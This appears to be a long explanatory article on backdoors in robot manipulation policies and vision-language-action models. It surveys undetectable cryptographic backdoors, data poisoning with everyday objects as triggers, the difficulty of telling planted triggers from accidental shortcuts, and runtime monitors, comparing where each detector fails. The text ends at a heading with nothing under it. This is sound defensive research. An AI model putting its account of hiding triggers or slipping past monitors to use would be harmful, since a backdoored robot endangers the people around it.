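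The other result shows how to hide a backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It covers only networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random numbers that training never changes. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For one type of network, detecting this would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. For another, it would require solving a hard statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis. According to Khilar, papers from 2026 extend such results to pretrained image networks and to a class of deeper networks, but all of them assume that the attacker constructs the weights.

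These theorems are not about poisoned data. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data-poisoning strategies "likely fail to be undetectable", because of methods such as spectral signatures. The theorems also don't show that an object on a table could serve as the secret key. A signature consists of exact input values, which a noisy camera is unlikely to reproduce. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that error-correcting codes could make the signature less fragile, but whether this could work through a camera is a separate question.

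The results matter most to a customer who outsources training. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that this customer could supply the random numbers used in training and require a cryptographic proof that the company followed the agreed procedure. Producing such a proof takes much more computation than the training. The proof also doesn't help a customer who relies on the company's expertise to choose the procedure.

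### Why poisoned data is different

Defenders have more hope against attackers who can only poison data. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if such an attacker can use the labels of poisoned examples to teach a model the rule for which inputs are triggers, a defender can learn that rule too. The defender needs equally many examples, correctly marked as triggered or untriggered, and can run the same training procedure on them. The attacker therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

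Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under one rule, the backdoor activated if the number at a single secret position was 512 or more. The backdoored models applied this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93%. Under the other rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sets of models scored about 50%, no better than guessing, although the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples.

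The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which an auditor lacks. With those examples, reconstructing the rule is no harder than planting it, but the theorem doesn't address how to get the examples or how to detect a backdoor. The proof is for poisoning through labels, so it doesn't directly cover clean-label poisoning.

In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing trigger-reconstruction method to help generate the examples. The trigger was one to ten text strings that all had to appear together. The defender could usually recover the rule for up to eight strings, but often needed more examples than when Kaneko supplied the correct answers. Most attempts failed with ten strings. Finding the first few triggers was therefore the harder part of the problem.

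### What can replace enumeration

If the backdoor came from contributed recordings, those recordings show the trigger object in at least one scene where it is supposed to work. The auditor can therefore rebuild recorded scenes instead of inventing new ones. For a dataset of 500 demonstrations, running one rollout from each starting scene takes about four hours and covers every scene the attacker contributed, with the right object, size and position. This takes much less time than testing a grid of all possible scenes. Rebuilding the scenes is easy in a simulator, but a real laboratory may no longer have the objects.

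Failing that, the auditor can edit one object at a time out of the recorded images and check whether the policy's predicted action changes. With ten objects per scene, 500 demonstrations give 5,000 comparisons for each time step the auditor chooses. A clean policy's predicted action will also change when the soup can is removed, so a change is only a reason to look more closely.

A team that downloaded the policy may have no recordings, but it can still test the objects the robot will encounter at work, in their usual places. This could prevent an accidental activation, but it would miss an object that an attacker brings in.

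Tests can also be much shorter than a full rollout. Xu and colleagues suggest focusing on critical moments, such as when the arm is holding something, and checking whether small changes to the scene make a dangerous action more likely. Each test needs only one image. At a tenth of a second per image, the policy could process the 8 million scenes from the earlier example in about nine days. The method works better for a backdoor that opens the gripper at once than for one that gradually steers the arm toward the wrong object.

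When the auditor has no idea what the trigger might be, it makes more sense to search for anything that makes the robot misbehave, using an optimiser or a simulated opponent as in the reconstruction methods above. This can find objects or arrangements that nobody thought to list. For VLAs, the auditor could also scan the instruction vocabulary, which might reveal a trigger phrase but not a physical trigger such as a cup.

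Goldwasser and colleagues also propose weakening some backdoors without finding them, by averaging the model's output over many slightly noisy copies of the input. The noise has to be larger than the change that activates the backdoor. If the trigger is a cup that fills part of the camera image, that much noise would probably hide the rest of the table too.

The remaining option is to monitor the robot while it works. A monitor only has to judge the scene in front of the camera, so it doesn't matter how many other scenes are possible. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) analyses this kind of defence, in which the defender has to recognise a randomly chosen trigger when it arrives. With realistic limits on computation, this is easier than learning the function that the model computes, but it becomes impossible if the model can be complex enough for its workings to be hidden.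 Kaneko points out that this negative result also assumes an attacker who chooses the model's function directly.

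## Can a planted trigger be told apart from an accidental correlation?

Recordings alone can't always show whether a trigger was planted. An attacker and an honest but careless operator can produce the same files, so telling them apart requires an assumption about what attacks look like or evidence from outside the data. Policies trained on ordinary data also react to irrelevant objects, so a robot that acts on the wrong object may have no planted backdoor. The difference matters a lot to an investigator but often less to an engineer, who may want to remove the reaction whatever its cause.

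### Backdoors that nobody planted

A natural backdoor is a backdoor-like weakness in a model that nobody poisoned. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* used trigger reconstruction to search for such weaknesses in 56 ordinary models, most of them image classifiers. The search found 315 natural triggers that were no larger than comparable planted ones, with at least one in every model. In one classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the image produced the chosen wrong answer for 93.8% of 50,000 test photographs. The comparable planted patch covered 4.6%.

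Some of the 315 triggers replace half the image with half of a picture from another class, so it is not surprising that they change the classifier's answer. The smaller patches are harder to dismiss. Triggers computed on three classifiers usually worked more than 70% of the time on other classifiers trained on the same images, so the training data seem to be a major cause.

These triggers are computed patterns, not physical objects. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched two public photo collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for real objects that could serve as triggers. They counted how often each pair of objects appeared together and picked out objects (including jeans, chairs, wheels and doormats) that often appeared alongside many others. An attacker could use these without taking or editing any photographs.

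The attacker would still have to change the labels. Networks trained on the original Open Images labels never gave the attacker's label to photographs containing the trigger object. When the researchers relabelled photographs so that a fifth of the training data was poisoned, the networks gave that label to 68% of photographs containing the trigger, while their accuracy on clean photographs fell from 79% to 72%. An object therefore becomes a trigger only if it goes with a particular label in the training data or, in robot data, a particular action.

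A backdoor can arise by accident. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) ranked the images in a large web collection by how isolated their representations were, then checked the most isolated ones by hand. They found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, which made up about 0.03% of the collection. A trigger reconstructed from their own model worked on 92% of test photographs, and one reconstructed from a public model trained on a larger collection worked on 99%. The researchers call the backdoor unintentional, which is plausible for a birthday cake, but the pictures and captions can't prove it.

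### Shortcuts in robot policies

Roboticists know the same problem as shortcut learning. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) gives a definition that divides an observation into features $u$ that should determine the action, such as the target's shape and position, and features $v$ that should not, such as the background. An ideal policy satisfies

$$P(a\mid u,v)=P(a\mid u)$$

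so that once $u$ is fixed, changing $v$ has no effect on the action $a$. A policy that has learned a shortcut violates this condition. So does a backdoored policy, with the trigger object as $v$, and nothing in the definition depends on how the violation came about.

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulator test of three policies, all trained on a large pooled dataset. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of the training data. Pooled datasets encourage this mistake because each laboratory records its own tasks in its own surroundings, so a policy can identify the task from the surroundings.

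Xing and colleagues measure how much they give away on a scale from 0 to 1. For two equally large sub-datasets with no tasks or camera viewpoints in common, the value is

$$\frac{4}{C+4}$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies, in bits, of the tasks and viewpoints within each sub-dataset. If each laboratory records one task from one viewpoint, $C$ is 0 and the value is 1, so the viewpoint identifies the task exactly. If each records four tasks from four viewpoints, in every combination and equally often, $C$ is 8 and the value falls to a third.

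They also tested this on a real arm by fine-tuning π0 on two tasks, each recorded from a different viewpoint, then giving it one task's instruction while showing it the other task's viewpoint. It succeeded only 20% of the time and often carried out the task that went with the viewpoint.

Irrelevant objects can also mislead a policy. In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small policies on 100 clean demonstrations for each of two pick-and-place tasks. In tidy simulated scenes, the policies succeeded 98.5% and 99.7% of the time. When they added other objects and containers, some matching those used in the task in colour or shape, the success rates fell to 39.5% and 14.0%. On a real arm, successes fell from 17 and 16 out of 20 to zero on both tasks.

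In a simulated test with three other objects of the target's colour on the table, the policies picked up the right object only 39% of the time. After a correct pick, they nearly always lifted and placed the object properly, so they could still control the arm. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) reports similar mistakes in OpenVLA and π0 on a real arm. With distractors present, the models often reached for the closest object, such as a carrot instead of a knife.

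An onlooker could easily mistake this for GoBA, in which the arm also moves competently toward the wrong object. An auditor can check whether other objects of the same colour have the same effect, which would suggest ordinary confusion. But this test is not conclusive, because the bandana backdoor described earlier also responded to many hats and headbands.

### The indistinguishability argument

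Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the label "cat", which was still correct. The trained classifier then tended to label other things "cat" when they had a hat on. It could have learned the same association from untampered photographs in which cats happened to wear hats. Even with a classifier trained on the original ImageNet, adding a tennis ball to a photograph of something else can change the answer to "tennis ball".

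The argument can be written as odds. For a dataset $S$,

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid S)}{P(\text{accident}\mid S)}=\frac{P(S\mid\text{attack})}{P(S\mid\text{accident})}\times\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{accident})}$$

If an attack and an accident are equally likely to produce the training files, examining the files doesn't change the odds that the trigger was planted. A detector can tell them apart only by assuming that attacks tend to produce different data from accidents. Spectral signatures, for example, rely on poisoned examples being distinguishable from clean ones in the network's representations, and Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being small.

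### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be how strongly a model favours the recorded label, on average, for an example with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ of its training examples have that feature. The example itself is not among them. The feature's strength is the gain from adding one more:

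$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

A backdoor must make the model respond to the trigger after training on only a few poisoned examples. The trigger's strength, meaning how much one more example containing it changes the model's response, must therefore be high at some point as those examples are added. If another feature found in equally many examples were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the weaker one.

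To measure strength, the researchers trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, usually half the dataset, and estimated how much each training image affected the output on every other image. Poisoned images reinforce one another, since each makes the model more confident about the labels of the rest. The detector searches for the group of images with the most mutual reinforcement. It starts with a random group and swaps images in and out as long as this increases the reinforcement. It repeats this search 1,000 times for each of several group sizes and gives the highest scores to the images that appear most often in the final groups.

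The researchers tested the detector on eight backdoors, with 1.5% to 10% of the images poisoned. Without a defence, the networks classified between 11% and 76% of triggered images correctly, depending on the backdoor. After the researchers removed the highest-scoring tenth of the data (a fifth in one case) and retrained, the networks classified 83% to 85% correctly. With spectral signatures as the defence, they classified less than a third correctly for three of the backdoors. Using the detector lowered accuracy on clean images by two or three percentage points. ISPL, an older method that rests on a different assumption, did slightly better on six of the eight backdoors and worse on the other two.

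In one case the strongest-feature assumption failed at first. So many images were poisoned that every random half of the data already contained enough to implant the backdoor, so adding one more made no difference and the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. Using smaller random subsets fixed this. But the researchers knew which images were poisoned, and a defender who didn't might not notice the failure.

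### A cup on the table

A block of edited pixels rarely gets into honest recordings, so a defender can reasonably treat one as suspicious, but an ordinary object such as a cup can appear in honest recordings too. Suppose a dataset contains ten recordings in which a blue cup is on the table and the arm picks it up, although the instruction asks for the soup. An attacker could have made them, or an honest operator could have recorded ten runs of a cup-lifting task and uploaded them with the wrong instruction. If the files are identical in both cases, no test of them can show which happened. Testing the trained policy doesn't help either, because the same files and training procedure produce the same policy.

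The evidence in real cases is seldom so evenly balanced. An upload error would probably attach the same wrong instruction to the whole batch. Ten cup recordings spread over ten tasks, each with a different wrong instruction, are much harder to explain as an accident, and records of who made them can shift the odds further. Clean-label poisoning leaves less evidence. If a cup is in view whenever an operator opens the gripper early, the cup may be a trigger, or the operator may just keep one on that side of the table.

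The strongest-feature assumption is also less helpful here. If a dataset contains only ten demonstrations of folding a towel, each one makes the policy much better at the other nine, just as poisoned demonstrations reinforce one another, so the detector would probably flag them too. It would also take a lot of compute, since 100,000 one-hour training runs would keep a single GPU busy for more than 11 years. Khaddaj and colleagues tested the detector only on small photographs with edited triggers.

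Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) are more optimistic in *EX-RAY* about telling planted triggers from accidental ones. In an ordinary ImageNet classifier, they found that a small patch resembling a junco's eye and beak made the network classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos. Their method takes a reconstructed trigger and identifies the neurons that account for its effect. It then finds the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between the two classes, make the network classify hummingbirds as juncos and juncos as hummingbirds. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, the trigger consists of real junco features, and the method treats it as natural. On models from the TrojAI competition and elsewhere, the method removed 78% to 100% of a leading scanner's false alarms, but missed backdoors rose by up to 30%.

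But EX-RAY tests whether a trigger belongs to the class, not whether someone planted it. A hat is not part of a cat, so the method would probably classify a hat trigger as planted even if the cats in the data had worn hats by chance. The blue cup raises the same problem. A robot policy also has no pair of classes for EX-RAY to compare.

### Reviewing 508 suspicious episodes

Even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms when poison is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 episodes are poisoned, and a detector finds 80% of poisoned episodes and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It flags

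$$0.8\times10+0.05\times9{,}990=8+499.5\approx508$$

episodes. Only 8 of them are poisoned, or about one in 63, and another 2 poisoned episodes are not on the list. For half of the flagged episodes to be poisoned, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.08%. The 500 false alarms won't be a random sample either. Many will probably be rare tasks, recording errors and accidental correlations, which are the cases a reviewer will find hardest to tell from poison.

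The list still saves time, since watching its 508 episodes at two minutes each takes 17 hours, compared with 333 for the whole dataset. But a reviewer who sees some 60 harmless episodes for every poisoned one may stop looking closely, so it makes sense to sort the list first. Huang and colleagues noticed the birthday cakes because the same picture kept coming up. A robotics team could group flagged episodes by the objects in view, the operator and the recording session. If a cup appears in only ten episodes in the dataset and eight of them are on the list, the probability of a coincidence is about two in a billion by the earlier overlap calculation, though an honest mistake affecting all ten could also explain the pattern.

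Running a second detector on the flagged episodes would also help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 31 episodes would remain flagged, roughly six of them poisoned. But an unusual scene is likely to cause errors in both detectors, so the improvement would be smaller.

Deleting all 508 episodes is quicker but less attractive, because it would remove 5% of the clean data and leave two poisoned episodes in place. Huang and colleagues discarded 10% of their web collection with little effect on accuracy, but some of it was worthless, such as placeholders for missing images. In a robot dataset, the deleted episodes might include the only demonstrations of a rare task.

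### Whether the difference matters

Liu and colleagues think the distinction between planted and natural backdoors matters a great deal. They argue that nobody should use a model with a planted backdoor, but that natural backdoors are inevitable and developers shouldn't be blamed for them. False accusations are a real risk. In most of the TrojAI rounds that Reese and colleagues checked for such errors, at least half of the teams wrongly flagged between 4% and 14% of the clean models. Reese and colleagues suspect that these models had "natural vulnerabilities", a term they prefer because "trojan" implies intent, but they did not confirm this.

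The researchers who found the 315 natural backdoors consider them as dangerous as planted ones, because an attacker can exploit either. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), a study of models that process computer code, attributes the risk to a model's abnormal reliance on a feature rather than to the feature itself, but notes that the boundary between legitimate and backdoor-like features isn't always clear. For an engineer deciding whether a robot can work near people, abnormal reliance seems a better test than whether someone planted the trigger. The cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues work only for someone with a secret key, but anyone could set off a physical trigger by accident, for example by putting a cup on a table.

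Some repairs don't require knowing whether the reaction was planted or accidental. On the real arm, Xing and colleagues added demonstrations of a third object, recorded from both viewpoints. Success rose from 20% to 75%, and the policy stopped following the viewpoint. Chavan and colleagues pasted distractors into their clean demonstrations, and success in cluttered simulated scenes rose from 39.5% to 100% on one task and from 14% to 64% on the other. A team worried about a blue cup could remove the suspect episodes and record new ones in which the cup is present and the arm follows its instructions. No published study appears to have tested this on a backdoored robot policy, and pasting in random objects may not help if the trigger isn't among them.

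Repairs designed for planted backdoors don't always work on natural ones. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, switching off neurons that clean images rarely activate had little effect on natural backdoors, presumably because they use features the model needs for its normal task. Retraining one classifier on reconstructed patches worked better, cutting the success rate of natural patch triggers from 95% to 27% while lowering accuracy by two percentage points.

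An investigator still needs to know whether the correlation was planted, because that determines what to do with the rest of the data. If the ten cup recordings came from a mislabelled upload, correcting the instruction may be enough. If they came from an attacker, the two episodes the detector missed are still in the dataset, and everything else from the same contributor needs checking for other triggers.

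## Can a backdoor be caught when it activates on a running robot?

A monitor can often catch a backdoor as it activates, but its success depends heavily on the type of backdoor and on whether it has seen the robot's task before. In the main published comparison, the best method, TMT, detected 83% of activations of a physical-object backdoor on unfamiliar tasks, with false alarms in 8.6% of clean rollouts. Another method detected only 18% of these physical-object activations, although it detected every activation of a white-patch backdoor.

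Many defences proposed in 2026 monitor the robot while it runs. The trigger is then already in the camera image, so nobody has to guess it in advance, but the monitor has to give a result within a fraction of a second. Most monitors also need access to the policy's internal values and a set of trigger-free rollouts.

### STRIP: blending the image with others

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a runtime check for image classifiers. It blends each incoming image with $N$ randomly chosen clean images and runs the classifier on every blend. The classifier's answer for an ordinary handwritten 8 changes from blend to blend, but if the 8 carries a trigger for the answer 7, the trigger usually survives the blending and the answer stays 7.

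STRIP scores the image by the average entropy of the classifier's answers:

$$H=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Here $y_{n,i}$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to label $i$, out of $M$ labels, for blend $n$. A blend that splits the probability evenly between two digits has an entropy of 1. A 99% to 1% split has an entropy of 0.08. STRIP flags the image if the average entropy is too low. The defender needs only clean images to set the cutoff, for example at a level that 1% of them fall below.

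At that setting, STRIP missed none of 2,000 triggered images in tests on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, and at most 1.85% in tests on handwritten digits. Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs, and the check added 6.1 milliseconds to the classifier's 4.6.

STRIP was much worse at detecting triggers that were real objects. Wenger and colleagues ran it on their face-recognition networks with a cutoff meant to give 5% false alarms, and it caught between 11% and 41% of the photographs with a trigger, depending on the object. They attribute this to the blending of images, in which a block of bright pixels remains visible but a tattoo or a bandana fades into the other image. STRIP can also fail on digital triggers. *MISA* (2021) shows cases in which images with a trigger in their main part had higher entropy than clean images, whereas STRIP relies on their entropy being lower.

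Robot actions raise another problem for STRIP, which relies on the planted output staying the same when the rest of the picture changes, as the label "speed limit" does. A robot's planted action depends on the scene, so blending in another scene can change it. For example, an arm reaching for a box has to move left if the box is on the left, and down once the arm is above the box.

### Bera: erasing the suspicious patches

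Bera is the method for which Li and colleagues used UNICORN and BTI-DBF as baselines. It removes the trigger from the camera image before the policy acts on it. The policy's vision network divides the image into patches and computes a representation $b_j$ for each one. Before deployment, the defender collects these representations from about a fifth of the robot's successful clean episodes and computes their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. At runtime, each patch gets the score

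$$s_j=(b_j-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(b_j-\mu)$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the patch lies from the clean average relative to how much clean patches vary in that direction.

Some clean patches will exceed any useful cutoff. If 1% do, an image with 196 patches will contain about two such patches. Bera therefore keeps a suspicious patch only if it also receives a lot of attention, which is the weight a network gives to each patch when it combines information from across the image. Li and colleagues found that clean and triggered images had similar attention maps in the shallow layers, but that in the deeper layers attention moved from the task objects to the trigger. In each deeper layer, Bera sorts the patches into six groups by attention and selects the group with the highest average. The number of groups matches the number of joints in the arm, although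 it isn't clear why they should be related.

Bera then masks the patches that meet both conditions, and a decoder network redraws them using the rest of the image. The policy acts on the redrawn image.

In the checkerboard tests where UNICORN and BTI-DBF did poorly, Bera cut the rate of the planted unsafe action from 93% to 6.7% (16 of 240 triggered trials). Success on clean trials fell only from 85% to 83%. With the trigger in view, DexGraspVLA completed its original task 74% of the time. Blanking out the patches instead of redrawing them gave much worse results.

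The test conditions were favourable, with a conspicuous trigger and 30% of the training data poisoned. Li and colleagues don't report how often Bera flagged patches in clean images, but success on clean inputs fell only slightly, which suggests that unnecessary repairs did little harm.

### TrustVLA: checking whether a masked region explains the alarm

*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates deciding whether to raise an alarm from searching for the trigger. Several of the researchers also worked on Bera.

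The language model inside a VLA ends in a layer that scores every token in its vocabulary. TrustVLA applies this layer to each image patch at every depth of the network and treats the exponential of each score as evidence for that token. If $E$ is the total evidence at a patch and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, the patch's uncertainty is

$$\mathrm{EU}=\frac{V}{E+2V}$$

In clean images, uncertainty varies across the scene. A trigger that adds strong evidence everywhere reduces this variation. Suppose two patches have evidence of $2V$ and $4V$, which gives uncertainties of 0.25 and 0.17. If the trigger multiplies both amounts by ten, the uncertainties become 0.045 and 0.024, and the gap shrinks from 0.083 to 0.022.

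TrustVLA combines three measurements into one score:

$$R=r_{\text{collapse}}+r_{\text{evidence}}+r_{\text{early}}$$

$r_{\text{collapse}}$ rises when uncertainty is unusually low, $r_{\text{evidence}}$ rises when the total evidence is unusually high, and $r_{\text{early}}$ rises when uncertainty in the first layer varies more than usual between patches. The defender uses clean rollouts to scale each measurement and sets the alarm cutoff just above the highest scores those rollouts normally reach.

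After an alarm, TrustVLA picks out patches that receive more attention in the late layers than in the network as a whole. It groups them into candidate regions of at most 16 of the image's 256 patches and masks each region $S$ in turn. The drop in the score is

$$\Delta(S)=R(X)-R\big(M_S(X)\big)$$

where $X$ is the original input and $M_S(X)$ is the input with the region masked. A region counts as the trigger only if masking it brings the score back below the cutoff. TrustVLA then fills in the region from its surroundings. If no region passes, the robot should halt. The masking test shows that the region causes the alarm, which is good evidence, though not proof, that it also causes the planted behaviour.

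Fu and colleagues tested TrustVLA on BadVLA and on INFUSE, a backdoor designed to survive later fine-tuning. It detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered rollouts for BadVLA and all 2,000 for INFUSE, with no false alarms in 2,000 clean rollouts for each attack. With the BadVLA trigger present, TrustVLA raised the success rate on the original tasks from zero to between 84.0% and 97.6%, depending on the LIBERO suite.

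TrustVLA was also tested on a real robot arm, with a purple wooden block as the trigger for the BadVLA backdoor. Without TrustVLA, the block cut success to 1 of 30 trials on each of two tasks. With it, the arm succeeded in 15 of 30 trials on one task and 24 of 30 on the other, compared with 17 and 28 when there was no block.

The clean data have to be representative. In a separate test on saved data, calibrating with five clean samples gave 17% false alarms, while 40 samples gave 2.5%.

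### TMT: modelling clean tokens and the changes between layers

*TMT* uses two branches, either of which can raise an alarm. The token branch checks the representations that enter the VLA's main network, and the transition branch checks how they change from one layer to the next. The defender trains both on rollouts of the suspect policy with no trigger present, so the method needs no trusted reference policy.

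To train the token branch, the defender mixes clean tokens $X$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$Z=(1-t)X+t\epsilon$$

A network $f$ learns to predict $\epsilon-X$ from the mixture $Z$, the mixing level $t$ and a summary $c$ of the previous tokens. At $t=0$ the mixture contains no noise. The network can't know what $\epsilon$ was, and its average is zero, so the best prediction is $-X$. The network has learned to make this prediction only for tokens like those in clean rollouts. The anomaly score is the average squared error over $N$ tokens with $d$ values each:

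$$s_M=\frac{\lVert X+f(X,0;c)\rVert^2}{Nd}$$

For the transition branch, let $H_\ell$ be the representations at layer $\ell$. A second network $g$ learns to predict the change to the next layer,

$$\Delta_\ell=\frac{H_{\ell+1}-H_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

where $\sigma_\ell$ adjusts for the usual size of changes at that layer. The score averages the largest prediction errors, so a trigger that affects only a few tokens can still stand out.

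At runtime the transition branch monitors only one pair of adjacent layers. The method chooses this pair the first time the token branch flags a suspicious rollout on a familiar task and a statistical check of the transition errors confirms the flag. It picks the pair whose errors exceeded their normal level by the most. No person has to confirm that the rollout was malicious, so a false alarm could presumably lead to a poor choice.

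### How the monitors did on unfamiliar tasks

A robot doing a new task produces images and movements that were not in a monitor's training data, whether or not the robot has a backdoor. To test how this affects detection, *TMT* trained detectors on clean rollouts of three long LIBERO tasks and tested them on the remaining tasks. It used one VLA with three backdoors: BadVLA with a white patch, GoBA with the box, and DropVLA with a red dot and the word "carefully". It also tested detectors trained on clean rollouts of every task.

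The table gives the percentage of triggered rollouts detected, then the percentage of clean rollouts with a false alarm. The team adapted ReDiffuser, RND and LogpZO, which are general anomaly and failure detectors. RND, for example, uses only the robot's own state, such as its joint positions.

| Method | BadVLA, unfamiliar tasks | GoBA, unfamiliar tasks | DropVLA, unfamiliar tasks | GoBA, familiar tasks |
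|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 22.6 / 0.0 | 4.0 / 0.0 | 0.8 / 2.0 | 80.4 / 3.0 |
| TrustVLA | 100 / 0.6 | 18.0 / 50.9 | 0.4 / 0.4 | 18.6 / 22.2 |
| ReDiffuser | 100 / 4.0 | 15.1 / 0.3 | 22.8 / 0.0 | 69.0 / 4.4 |
| RND | 1.4 / 8.6 | 0.6 / 37.4 | 16.8 / 30.4 | 85.8 / 3.4 |
| LogpZO | 0.0 / 2.9 | 0.3 / 41.4 | 10.0 / 40.0 | 99.6 / 11.6 |
| TMT | 100 / 0.6 | 83.4 / 8.6 | 73.6 / 0.0 | 95.4 / 0.6 |

Against GoBA on unfamiliar tasks, TrustVLA's alarm was more likely to go off in a clean rollout than in a triggered one. RND and LogpZO worked well on familiar tasks, but on unfamiliar ones they raised false alarms in about 40% of clean rollouts and missed nearly every activation.

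STRIP failed for a different reason. Its cutoff was set on the three training tasks and was wrong for the others. Its scores still separated triggered rollouts from clean ones quite well, with an AUC of 0.94 for GoBA on unfamiliar tasks. *SAFE* (2025), which detects ordinary failures in VLAs, has the same problem. Its statistical method for setting cutoffs relies on the calibration data resembling the data in use, so the false alarm rate can drift when the task is new. A team can reduce this problem by recording some clean rollouts of each new task before relying on the monitor.

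A false alarm rate of 8.6% would still be a nuisance, because a robot that performs 200 tasks a day would stop about 17 times for no reason. Such rates are hard to lower because the monitor checks each rollout many times, and any check can raise a false alarm. If there are 60 checks per rollout and we treat them as independent, a false alarm rate of 0.15% per check gives about 8.6% per rollout. To get below 1% per rollout, the rate per check would have to be under 0.017%.

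TMT's lead warrants caution because its developers ran the comparison and adapted the rival methods themselves. They also describe the comparison as post hoc, so earlier results may have influenced some of their choices. However, they seem to have reproduced TrustVLA properly, since it performed about as well against BadVLA in their tests as Fu and colleagues had reported.

The choice of layers matters more, because TMT made it using a first triggered incident, which the other methods didn't use. Without the transition branch, the token branch detected only 0.6% of GoBA activations on unfamiliar tasks. TMT would probably miss an attacker's first use of the trigger if it came on an unfamiliar task, before TMT had chosen its layers.

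With two other VLAs, TMT again detected the most GoBA activations on unfamiliar tasks, but its lead was smaller. For π0.5, it detected 87.7% of activations with no false alarms, while the failure detector FIPER detected 86.7% with 8% false alarms. For VLA-Adapter, TMT detected 83.3% and ReDiffuser 79.7%, both with few false alarms.

### Why a purposeful backdoor is harder to notice

BadVLA makes the arm wander away from the objects, which it never does in a normal rollout. GoBA's movements also occur in clean rollouts and are wrong only because the instruction was for a different object. A monitor that checks for unusual movement may therefore miss GoBA, while one that checks for unfamiliar goals will also flag legitimate new tasks.

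RND gives the clearest test of this explanation because it doesn't use the camera. On familiar tasks, it detected 99.2% of BadVLA rollouts and 85.8% of GoBA rollouts at the same false alarm rate. GoBA's purposeful movement was harder to detect, but not by a huge margin.

Movement can't explain the much larger gap for TrustVLA, which raised its BadVLA alarms at the first check after the trigger appeared, before the arm had time to go astray. Its alarms must have come from the image or the network's internal response. BadVLA is probably easier to detect because its attacker controls the training and deliberately pushes the representations of triggered images away from those of clean ones. GoBA's attacker only adds demonstrations, and nothing in ordinary training rewards such a separation.

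A physical trigger is probably not the main obstacle to catching a backdoor. TrustVLA did well against the backdoor that Fu and colleagues planted with BadVLA's training method and triggered with the purple block. Good results against BadVLA may therefore be weak evidence that a defense can catch a backdoor planted through contributed recordings, whatever its trigger.

### Tests on real arms

*TMT* also tested GoBA on a real WidowX arm running π0.5, including the carrot task in which an eggplant makes the arm grasp a knife. The detector was trained on two pick-and-place tasks and tested on two others, with 30 rollouts per task. TMT detected every triggered rollout and raised no false alarms. TrustVLA detected none and raised false alarms in 8.3% of clean rollouts.

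RND matched TMT's perfect result, although it had missed nearly all GoBA activations on unfamiliar tasks in simulation. This suggests that the real-arm test was fairly easy, perhaps because the tasks were short and similar. There were no false alarms in 60 clean rollouts, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%.

*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* tested a simpler defence against its own backdoor, which made an arm drop a screw. The defence uses clean demonstrations to work out which parts of the image belong to the task. It then finds other regions that attract the policy's attention and overwrites those pixels before the policy processes the image. With the trigger present, the planted mistake occurred in 1 of 5 rollouts, and the arm completed the task in all 5. The paper doesn't explain how the arm made the mistake and still completed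 the task, but it may have dropped a screw and picked it up again.

Fine-tuning the policy on extra clean data did much worse. The planted mistake still occurred in 3 or 4 of 5 rollouts, and the arm never completed the task. However, five rollouts is a very small sample, since even a defence that worked half the time would succeed in all five about 3% of the time.

### Delay and computing cost

A monitor that reads the policy's internal values can raise an alarm before the robot carries out the resulting action. When *TMT* detected GoBA on unfamiliar tasks, it took an average of 0.28 policy queries after the trigger appeared, which usually leaves time to stop the arm before it reaches the box. For DropVLA, the average was 5.7 queries. That backdoor can open the gripper almost at once, so many alarms would come after the robot had dropped what it was holding.

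Policies that output several actions at a time add a further delay. If someone puts a cup on the table just after a query, the monitor won't process an image of it until the next query.

Some methods are too slow to use on a running robot. STRIP has to run the policy on many blended images, and *TMT* left it out of the real-arm test because it exceeded the time available per query. TMT's token branch takes about 3.4 milliseconds. Fu and colleagues report that TrustVLA takes 6 to 21 milliseconds per query on clean rollouts, compared with a little over 100 for the policy itself. TrustVLA searches for the trigger only after an alarm, but their logs imply that each search takes about 0.4 seconds, during which a robot would have to pause or finish its previous actions.

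The industrial defence had little effect on the arm's output. In ten minutes of continuous work on a desktop graphics card, the arm completed 32 cycles with the defence and 31 without it. On a small onboard computer, it completed 29 with the defence and 32 without it.

### Triggers that belong in the scene

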